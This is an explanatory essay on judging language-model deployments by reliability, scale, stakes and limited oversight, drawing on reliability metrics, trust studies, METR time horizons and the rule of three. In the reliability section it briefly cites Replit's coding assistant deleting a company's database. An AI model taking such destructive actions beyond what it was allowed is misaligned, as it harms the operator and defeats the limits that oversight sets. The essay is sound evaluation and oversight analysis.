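# Judging whether language models have a large positive impact on society: reliability, scale, stakes and limited oversight

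## The four conditions and what they are meant to show

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it to predict the next word in books, articles, websites and other documents. People then compare its answers and mark the better ones, and Bocconi University's *Thinking Through Machines* explains that the model learns from those marks to follow instructions and respond to questions. An agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing a customer's record. An agent that gets a refund wrong has paid out the money, rather than only making a false statement as a chatbot would.

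*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 figures showing that more than 700 million people use OpenAI's ChatGPT every week and that 30% of their messages relate to paid work. These figures don't show whether anyone relies on the models for work that matters, meaning work where someone would be hurt or lose money if an output were wrong and nobody caught it.

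One way to judge whether language models have a large positive impact on society is to look for work that meets four conditions at once. First, the system does the work reliably, which means its results are consistent, hold up in unusual cases and, when wrong, are wrong in predictable and limited ways. Second, it works at scale, handling many cases and a large share of all such cases. Third, the stakes are high, meaning a single wrong output can do serious harm. Fourth, there is little oversight, or human checking that can still change the outcome, before, during or after the system acts.

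Each condition alone is weak evidence of a large positive impact. A toy that tells bedtime stories may work reliably every night for years, but nobody would lose anything if it stopped. Millions of people may ask a chatbot for a birthday card joke, but a bad joke does little harm. The stakes are high when a law firm drafts court filings with a model, because an invented precedent can lose a case. But if a lawyer looks up every citation before filing, the client is still relying on the lawyer. A program may choose the pictures on a lobby screen unsupervised because nobody minds which picture comes up.

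The four conditions are stronger evidence together than separately, because each rules out an uninteresting explanation of the others. People leave the lobby screen unsupervised because nothing important depends on it, which can't be the reason when the stakes are high. The law firm's clean record may be the lawyer's doing, an explanation that low oversight rules out. A few dozen unsupervised cases can end well by luck, but this is less plausible over many thousands. If the model were unreliable, using it at scale with high stakes and little oversight would simply be reckless.

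The reason for combining the four conditions is roughly economic. Checking takes time and money, so people would like to stop, but those who bear the consequences of errors have a reason to continue. If people stop checking high-stakes work done at scale, and the work keeps going well, that is evidence that their trust in the system is justified.

The fact that people have stopped checking a system is only evidence that it is reliable. People also stop because they are busy, because a manager has cut the reviewers' hours, or because the system is right so often that checking feels pointless. If failures are rare and severe, these habits can last a long time before they are corrected. A judge therefore cannot infer reliability from the absence of checks, and needs measurements from somebody who is still checking to show that the system "keeps going well". A reviewer's name on a form does not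 amount to oversight either, and *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) urges organisations to engineer real human oversight instead of relying on a reviewer's nominal presence.

The conditions also affect one another. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that more reliable agents can take on longer and more consequential tasks with less human oversight. The failures that remain then do more harm. A good record on small tasks is therefore weak grounds for delegating large ones.

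### Trusted, trustworthy and beneficial

"People trust this model", "this model is trustworthy" and "this model does good" are separate claims. It is easy to infer each from the one before, but each needs its own evidence.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) treats trust as an attitude of the user and trustworthiness as a property of the model. It uses the word "contract" for the particular behaviour the user counts on, and a model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep to it. The contract has to be explicit, and it holds only in a particular context. For example, a model that classifies medical samples may do well on samples like those in its training data and badly on samples with uncommon features. In the paper's account, trust also requires risk, so it does not arise where the user has nothing to lose. This is a good reason to include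 stakes among the four conditions.

On their account, trust is warranted when trustworthiness causes it. A user might trust a program because its screens look polished. If the program's predictions got worse, the screens would look the same and the user would trust it just as much, so the trust is unwarranted, even if the program happens to be good. This suggests testing whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again.

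Jones and colleagues ran a similar test. Their participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first experiment the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. For some participants the adviser was always right in the early conversations, and for others it was always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they sided with the always-right adviser 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they sided with the always-right adviser 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time. Even with feedback, participants in the first experiment who had just seen the adviser get four questions in a row wrong still accepted its answer to a fifth, one they felt unsure about, 61% of the time.

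These were hard, counterintuitive questions. Participants in the first experiment did about as well as chance on them, and their conversations lasted little more than a minute. An accountant who uses a model on accounts every day should do better. But people often consult a model because they do not know the answer, and many never learn whether the advice was right. In that situation, heavy use is almost no evidence that the model is trustworthy. The finding also applies to organisations. One that has stopped checking outputs and does not track outcomes is in the same position as the no-feedback group.

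A track record can warrant trust. Jacovi and Miller compare this to trusting a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The past cases must resemble the future ones for this to work. Jacovi and Miller note that data from real use are the most representative but often lack verified answers to score against. Test sets include those answers but are less representative of real use.

Dependability doesn't show that a system does good, since a system can be perfectly dependable in a harmful job. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that they mostly did what the user asked, even where this could cause harm. Benefit also depends on what would happen to the same cases without the system. A dependable tool that replaces an equally dependable clerk adds little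 beyond lower cost and greater speed. A more fallible tool may do a lot of good where people would otherwise get no help, provided its errors don't leave them worse off than no help would.

### The deployment as the unit of judgement

The question "Are language models beneficial?" has no testable answer as phrased, because the same model may write a wedding speech, answer a question about chest pain and edit a payroll program. These uses differ in how often the model errs, how much damage an error does and who is watching. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports on a workshop about GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model, where someone asked what metrics could show whether language models benefit society. The participants agreed that this was "challenging but important". Some also stressed that risks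 vary widely between uses, with running a suicide hotline as an extreme case. One of the questions left open was what tests would qualify a model as safe or unsafe in a particular context.

Stanford HAI's *Language Models are Changing AI* describes an evaluation project that divides the uses of language models into scenarios, each with a task, a domain (the text's genre, who wrote it and when) and a language. These scenarios are enough for comparing models in a laboratory. Judging the models' effect on society also requires considering the people and systems around them, which can correct a model's errors or make them worse.

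The unit of judgement is therefore the deployment, meaning one system, including its model, tools and checks, doing one task for one population over a stated period. Arithmetic in *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) illustrates why the whole system matters. If an agent must complete *n* dependent steps and gets each right independently with probability *p*, it completes them all with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time, so a score for single steps would greatly overstate the deployment's reliability. An automatic check, such as a test that rejects faulty code, can raise the success rate.

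A judge first writes down six facts, before seeing any results, so that nobody can later narrow the task or shorten the period to make the results look better. The table gives these facts for an invented case in which a group of clinics uses a language model to sort patients' messages.

| Fact | Entry for the clinics | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | A named model release, the clinics' instructions, access to the appointment calendar, and a filter that sends any mention of chest pain to a nurse | A new release or a reworded instruction can change the error rate |
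| Task | Mark each message "today", "this week" or "routine" and book the appointment | "Helps with messages" would also cover drafting replies, which go wrong differently |
| Population | Adults who write in English or Spanish to 12 city clinics | Good results for adults are weak evidence about children |
| Period | 1 March to 31 August | Bad weeks count along with good ones |
| Comparator | A nurse reads the messages each morning; weekend messages wait until Monday | The benefit is the difference from this |
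| Who can stop it | The duty nurse can move an appointment; the medical director can switch the system off | Somebody must be able to act before the harm occurs |

The last row deserves more care than it usually gets. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) says the practical question about a system is what it can change outside the chat window, and how much of that it can do without review. At the clinics, the system can fill a calendar. If the nurse sees only the messages marked "today", nobody checks a heart patient's message that was marked "routine", even if the procedure manual requires it.

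### From a list of warnings to working systems

Ouyang and colleagues introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human demonstrations and rankings. Human raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source, the InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues warned that in many domains developers should deploy language models "only with great care, or not at all". Their examples were medical diagnosis, classifying people by protected characteristics, deciding who is eligible for credit, employment or housing, political advertising, and law enforcement.

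The list mixes two kinds of worry. Medical diagnosis is on it largely because mistakes there are dangerous, and more reliable models can reduce that danger. Classifying people by their religion might be objectionable even if the model made no mistakes, so greater reliability would not remove that objection.

Three years later, people in the field still disagreed about whether anyone was already using language models in safety-critical domains. Marcus (2025), in *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?*, argued that models that break the rules of chess should not run armies or infrastructure, and suggested pausing their rollout in safety-critical domains. In reply, Dave Orr and Boaz Barak agreed about the danger but doubted that such use had begun. Adler, who also replied, pointed to the heavy use of OpenAI's models in healthcare. Barak answered that a chatbot that doctors or patients consult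 would not count, because it does not make the decision, but a model controlling a surgical robot would. Much of this dispute was about oversight, although it appeared to be about stakes, and "healthcare" was too broad a category to settle it.

Barak also described a difficult stage that the field might reach, in which failures would be rare enough to tempt people into handing over sensitive tasks, but developers still could not reduce the failure rate as far as they wanted. A deployment would first appear to meet all four conditions at that stage.

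Some of the uses on the 2022 list now exist. According to *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), organisations increasingly build language models into high-stakes work such as medical diagnosis, financial advice, legal research and infrastructure control, where one confident falsehood can outweigh many correct answers. Human checks have mostly stayed in place. *From Determinism to Delegation* reports that most companies in regulated fields still require a person to approve destructive actions before they take effect.

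New Lines Institute's *The Safety-Critical Standard* (2026) holds that complex machine-learning models come with no performance guarantees, so even the best of them cannot be trusted without supervision where failure would cause harm. No deployment of a language model can meet a standard that requires a guarantee. But human professionals offer no guarantee either, as two of the replies to Marcus pointed out, and institutions get dependable results from fallible people by having them check one another. A better objection to unsupervised use is that we understand human failings much more fully than those of models. A model may also make the same mistake in every similar case on the same day, which a thousand separate clerks would be unlikely to do. These are reasons to demand more evidence, but they don't show that no evidence could be enough.

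No standard text sets out the four-part test, but published frameworks each cover part of it. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) proposes human review for high-risk actions and a gradual reduction in human intervention as a system proves reliable. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar proposal but keeps every increase in autonomy subject to monitoring and audit. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) asks researchers to report the rate of unsafe actions and the severity of violations alongside task success. Narrower work includes the US Food and Drug Administration's two-axis framework for stakes, a set of reliability metrics from Princeton, and a study of agent autonomy by the AI company Anthropic.

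Under frameworks that loosen oversight in stages, operators check a system less after it has performed well. Someone applying the four-part test instead infers that a system performs well from the fact that its operators check it less. That inference is sound only if the operators went through the earlier stages. *From Determinism to Delegation* describes the usual stages: a "shadow mode" in which the agent proposes and a person decides, then human checkpoints for consequential actions, then independence within fixed limits. Anyone applying the test to a system that nobody checks should ask for the records from when people did check it.

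## Measuring reliability beyond the average success rate

People usually report a system's reliability as a success rate, the share of test tasks it got right with one try at each. Suppose two systems both score 50% on the same 100 tasks. The steady system solves the same 50 tasks every time, while the erratic system has an even chance of solving each task on every try. Anyone who repeats the test a few times learns which tasks the steady system can do and can give the rest to a person. This doesn't work for the erratic system, because it may fail a task it solved before.

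Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference with a score they call outcome consistency. For each task they take the success rate *p* over several runs, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the results over all tasks. A task that always succeeds (*p* = 1) or always fails (*p* = 0) contributes 1, and a task that succeeds half the time contributes 0. The steady system therefore scores 1 and the erratic system 0. With only a few runs, an erratic system tends to score too high, because short streaks of luck look like consistency. Coin-flipping would score 0.2 on average over five runs and 0.33 over three.

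Consistency matters even though most cases arrive only once in real use, because two patients who message a clinic with the same symptoms should get the same answer. If the system might have failed on a second try, its past success is also a poor guide to the next similar case.

A model can be highly consistent and still perform badly, because consistency counts repeated failure as much as repeated success. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of models on land changes in satellite images, includes counts for 226 questions that each model answered three times. The last two columns here are calculated from those counts.

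| Model | Right all three times | Right once or twice | Never right | Average success | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 | 89% | 0.95 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 184 | 11 | 31 | 84% | 0.96 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 100 | 84 | 40% | 0.61 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 44 | 53 | 129 | 31% | 0.79 |

Qwen 3.7 Flash has a lower average success rate than GPT-6 Luna but is more consistent, because it fails the same 129 questions on every attempt. The two models get about the same number of questions right on every attempt. An operator who could recognise in advance the questions Qwen always fails might reasonably prefer it.

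### At least once, or every time

Developers summarise repeated tries with two measures that are easy to confuse. "Pass@k" is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and "pass^k" is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k is *p*ᵏ. If *p* is 90%, a system is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight tries, but has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight.

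The right measure of reliability depends on what happens to the wrong attempts. A program that checks mathematical proofs will reject the bad ones, so one good attempt in eight is enough. An agent that issues refunds has no such check, and every attempt pays out money, so its best result in eight tries is the wrong figure for a supplier to advertise.

The 43% also assumes that every task is equally hard for the system. If the system always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, it will succeed eight times in a row on 90% of the tasks. An average of 90% is therefore compatible with any figure from 43% to 90%, and only repeated runs of each task can show the actual figure.

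### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton took their framework from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as several properties rather than one. They define twelve measures in four groups. Each measure is scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The table lists the main ones.

| Dimension | What they measure | How they calculate it |
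|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs | Average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks |
| | Same kinds of action, in the same order | 1 − average difference between pairs of runs |
| | Same cost and time | e^(−*v*), where *v* is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean |
| Robustness | Performance when tools fail, data formats change or users reword a request | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
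| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score, which reflects both | 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is confidence and *y* is 1 for success, 0 for failure |
| Safety | Rule violations and their severity | 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations) |

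One example of inconsistency is an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical requests and denies it on the other two. If approval is correct, the agent's success rate *p* is 0.6, and the task contributes only 0.04 to the consistency score. A system whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when customers write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" scores 0.75 (60/80) for robustness.

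A system's confidence scores can be well calibrated without discriminating between its successes and failures. A system that reports 80% confidence on every case and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify the errors. A system that reports 99% on each success and 98% on each failure is badly overconfident about the failures, yet an operator who noticed the pattern could catch every error by sending all cases below 99% to a person. Discrimination is probably more valuable than calibration in a deployment with little oversight, because it determines whether the few cases a person checks are the ones that need checking.

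The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the worst violations are rare. Averaging would barely lower the score of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. They treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint, much as aviation regulators set separate targets for catastrophic failures.

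But the safety score is also an average, so it can hide the same thing. It weights minor violations at 0.25, moderate ones at 0.5 and severe ones at 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a severe one in 1% of tasks. A severe violation could be deleting a company's database, as Replit's coding assistant did. Most companies would care which of the two agents they used, so anyone judging them needs the list of violations as well as the score.

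### What the Princeton tests found

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA's 165 general-assistant tasks involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, with agents that change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the 26 that had passed verification.

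Each model attempted each task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. The remaining variation came from sources such as server load and hardware rounding. They also used another model to help write five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data the agents received. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. A language model checked the logs for broken rules.

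Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and severe violations were rare. Oddly, many models still had trouble when a user reworded the request, though most coped well with failing tools and changed formats.

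Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. This is the most awkward result for anyone hoping to reduce human checking, because the models' confidence now roughly matches how often they fail overall, but on open-ended work it has not become a better guide to which answers are wrong.

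These results come from the version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. An earlier preprint contained a mistake in the outcome-consistency calculation, so its consistency figures are not comparable with the new ones.

Almost every agent scored higher on predictability on the 26 verified τ-bench tasks than on all 50. A wrong answer key can make a rightly confident agent look overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve on the verified tasks, so wrong answer keys do not explain the low consistency scores.

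The researchers list several limitations. The two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what agents do. Each model ran inside only one "scaffold", the program that gives it tools and passes on its commands, and another scaffold might have produced different results. The model that graded safety can make mistakes, and the choice of measures is partly subjective. A temperature of zero may also make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

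Newer models may be more consistent from run to run. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored about 0.95 on the *EarthRecord* counts. But each model tried those questions only three times, and the questions have definite answers, whereas GAIA's open-ended tasks leave more room for runs to differ.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and two models with equal accuracy can fail in quite different ways. Some might object that a good enough model will be reliable anyway. The paper accepts this for a model that never errs, since it always gives the right outcome and can safely report complete confidence.

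The objection is stronger than their reply acknowledges. Once average success *a* passes 50%, outcome consistency cannot fall below (2*a* − 1)². That minimum is 0.64 at 90% success and 0.96 at 99%, so high enough accuracy guarantees high consistency, though not the other dimensions of reliability. A system that is right 99% of the time may still be as confident in its errors as in its successes, and the 1% may include its most damaging actions. As accuracy rises, consistency becomes less informative, and it becomes more useful to examine discrimination and the severity of the remaining failures.

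Models that answer nearly every question correctly on a single try can score noticeably lower when they must succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google study by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the scoring required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

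Part of that drop is arithmetic, because four independent tries at 96% to 98% would all succeed only 85% to 92% of the time. Occasional errors in scattered places are enough to explain the result. The exam also overstates how often a model would fail on easy questions in general, because its starting questions were ones that at least one of five models had already got wrong at least once in four tries. It is better evidence of where failures occur. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text. A deployment that reads photographs or scanned forms therefore needs its own tests, even if the model excels at text.

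### Longer tasks and higher standards

Tests of long tasks show how much a result depends on the success rate required. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Its "50% time horizon", introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), is the length of task that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR runs models on software tasks that people have also done, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It estimates an 80% horizon in the same way.

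The two horizons can differ widely. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model from 2026, the 50% horizon was about 16 hours and the 80% horizon about 4 hours.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% standard does not address reliability, and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. He is right that neither the 50% nor the 80% horizon describes work that people could leave unchecked. On METR's curve, Mythos Preview's odds of success rise from even (50%) on 16-hour tasks to four to one (80%) on 4-hour tasks, so they double each time the task length halves. If that pattern continued, the model would reach 99% success only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

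That figure is an illustration, not an estimate, because the curve is least trustworthy at such lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes.

Even the published horizons are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Cotra (2026) of METR, gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved nearly all of METR's tasks, so there were few failures from which to estimate its limit. The estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in these times as large as the spread between individual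 people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. Someone judging a deployment needs to know whether a given model can handle, for example, a four-hour job, and METR's data are weaker evidence of that than of improvement from model to model.

The tasks also differ from ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin stresses that a computer can score all of them, none involves other autonomous agents, and very few penalize mistakes. METR's researchers have acknowledged these differences, and in November 2026 they added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker on work that required judgement. When asked to design new evaluations, the models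 produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

Data from real work show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model but only 35% of the time at launching it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

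Those minutes aren't directly comparable with METR's hours. METR timed generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. Naam also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for vague or impossible requests. Still, dividing Mythos Preview's 4 hours by ten gives 24 minutes, which is longer than either company's figure, even though the companies were using newer models. A benchmark horizon therefore shouldn't replace measuring the actual work.

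### Failures in the rare cases that matter most

If the clinics' message sorter from the previous section receives 1,000 messages, ten of them urgent, and marks every one "routine", it is right 99% of the time. It gives the same answer on every run, however the patient words the message, so it also scores perfectly on outcome consistency and prompt robustness. If it reports 99% confidence each time, it is perfectly calibrated too. Yet it is useless, because it misses every urgent message.

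In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found a case in which a common way of scoring language models' forecasts conceals errors in the situations that matter. They studied forecasts of quantities whose growth accelerates and may then suddenly stop, such as infections in an epidemic or prices in a housing bubble. Each model gave five points of a probability distribution, including a high value that it estimated the outcome had only a 10% chance of exceeding. The researchers scored the whole distribution against what happened, then checked whether models with better general benchmark scores forecast better. They report the result as a rank correlation, which is positive if more capable models forecast better and negative if they forecast worse.

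In simulated epidemics that a public-health measure ended, the correlation was −0.62. When the simulated series grew linearly before a similar drop, it was +0.61. More capable models detected the accelerating growth and extended it further, so their high-end forecasts were far above the outcome. The same reversal appeared in real data on COVID-19, US house prices and hyperinflation. One model forecasting 1980s Brazilian inflation wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but it still followed the trend, and its central forecasts were about seven million times too high.

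Yes-or-no scoring hid the problem in forecasts about a strategy game. At the longest range, the correlation was −0.42 when the researchers scored the whole distribution, but +0.45 when they asked only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country's treasury would exceed its earlier level. A forecast can be right about whether the treasury will exceed that level and still be far off on the amount. A hospital that ordered beds based on a forecast with that kind of error would order far too many or too few.

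The study does not show that failures are generally concentrated in the most serious cases. The correlation did not reverse on influenza data. Telling the models that they were forecasting COVID-19 turned the correlation positive, though the same kind of hint made no difference for hyperinflation. The researchers had picked the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their growth had broken. To avoid that selection, they also tested 1,339 measles outbreaks, one for each state and season, and the correlation still fell from +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 at 20 weeks. But the high forecasts in that test tracked the actual peaks better, and much of the penalty came from ordinary seasons with few cases. In other work too, a system can get worse on one identifiable kind of case while its headline score improves, and nobody will notice unless they score that kind of case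 separately, using a measure that reflects the size of the error.

### What a judge should ask to see

How strict to be depends on who checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable working alone. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores before an agent moves from a trial to real customers, and warn that developers can tune a system to the scores without fixing the faults behind them. For the clinics' message sorter, a judge could ask the supplier for:

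- the result of every run on every test message, with at least five runs each, for the exact version that the clinics will use;
- results on the same messages in patients' own wording, including misspellings and Spanish, and with the appointment calendar out of service;
- the system's confidence on each message beside the correct answer, and the error rate among messages it would handle without a nurse;
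- each broken rule as a separate entry, with what happened and how serious it was;
- results for urgent messages on their own, with the number tested, since a perfect score on six messages means little;
- the name of whoever decided the correct answers, and a sample of those answers for a doctor to check.

If a supplier has only a single-run average, the clinics can produce most of these records themselves before any patient depends on the system, by running it several times on old messages whose outcomes they already know.

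## Scale: from a test record to the failures expected in use

Running the message sorter on old messages gives the clinics a failure rate. To estimate how many failures to expect in use, they also need the number of messages it will handle.

### Counting cases instead of users

Companies usually publish how many users they have. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Four months earlier, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) had put the number at more than 1 billion.

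Such figures depend on who counts as a user. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts people as active if they sent at least one message in the previous seven days. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports a figure that also covers other OpenAI products, including its coding tool Codex. Google and Meta each report about a billion monthly users for their assistants, but TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes that monthly counts are not comparable with ChatGPT's weekly ones.

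None of these figures is a count of cases. Someone who asks for one joke a week and someone who asks about their medication every day each count as one user. An agent that processes 10,000 insurance claims overnight may have a single user. Message counts are a little closer to a count of cases. The software vendor Panto reports, citing an OpenAI paper, that 700 million users sent 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025, about 26 each.

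But a count of messages doesn't separate jokes from questions about medication. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) sorted conversations from four countries by purpose and found that between 55% (Nigeria) and 64% (Brazil) were personal rather than for work or coursework. These categories don't show the stakes either, since a question about chest pain and one about a recipe both count as personal. There is also the least public data on the deployments most likely to meet all four conditions. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, so OpenAI says it probably underrepresents business and technical uses.

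The operator of a deployment can count cases directly. Suppose the clinics' sorter receives 100,000 messages in its six months and marks 70,000 of them "routine", which no nurse then reads. To estimate how many urgent messages nobody will see, the clinics should multiply 70,000 by the share of messages marked "routine" that are actually urgent.

The other part of scale, the system's share of all such cases, affects whether people can still check its work against their own and take over from it. If the sorter handles 5% of the city's patient messages, nurses still sort the other 95%. The clinics can compare its sorting with theirs, and the nurses could take over if the clinics switched it off. If it handles 95%, few people may be left who know how to do the work.

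### The rule of three

A test without failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose a system fails on each case with probability *p*, independently of the other cases. It then gets through *n* cases without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and take logarithms:

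(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the actual rate were higher, a clean record of this length would occur less than 5% of the time. The actual rate may be far lower, so the bound should not be read as an estimate.

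If a test of 250 cases, the number of patients reviewed in Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.2%. The table multiplies such bounds by 100,000 cases.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
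| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

Supporting a failure rate of one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 test cases without a failure, three times as many as the deployment will handle. A single failure during the test raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n* for *n* cases, which is 1.9% for 250 cases.

The rule applies separately to each kind of case that matters. For very small samples, the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is more accurate than 3/*n*. If a test contains only six urgent messages and the sorter gets all six right, it could still be missing 39% of urgent messages.

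Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, for an observer who knows only that a program has run for a time *t* without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time *s* without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). There is therefore an even chance of a failure before the clean record doubles. If we count cases instead of hours, a system with 250 clean cases has an even chance of failing within the next 250, and about a quarter of 1% chance of getting through the next 100,000 without a failure.

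### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Engineers faced this limit decades before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that must fail on no more than one ten-hour mission in a billion, a standard of the kind used for aircraft control. A program that just met this standard would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years to see a failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

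Finding and fixing faults during testing improves reliability less than one might expect. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command-and-control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so the ones that remain seldom cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

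*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) makes similar calculations for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Because cars do sometimes kill people, a developer might instead want to estimate the death rate to within 20%. If the rate were the same as for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars do no worse than human drivers on injuries.

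Language models avoid part of this problem because testers can run them much faster than real cases arrive. Butler and Finelli recognised that faster testing makes a large difference. If the software in their example received one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall from over a million years to 1.3 years. With enough computers, the clinics could run a year of messages through the sorter in an afternoon.

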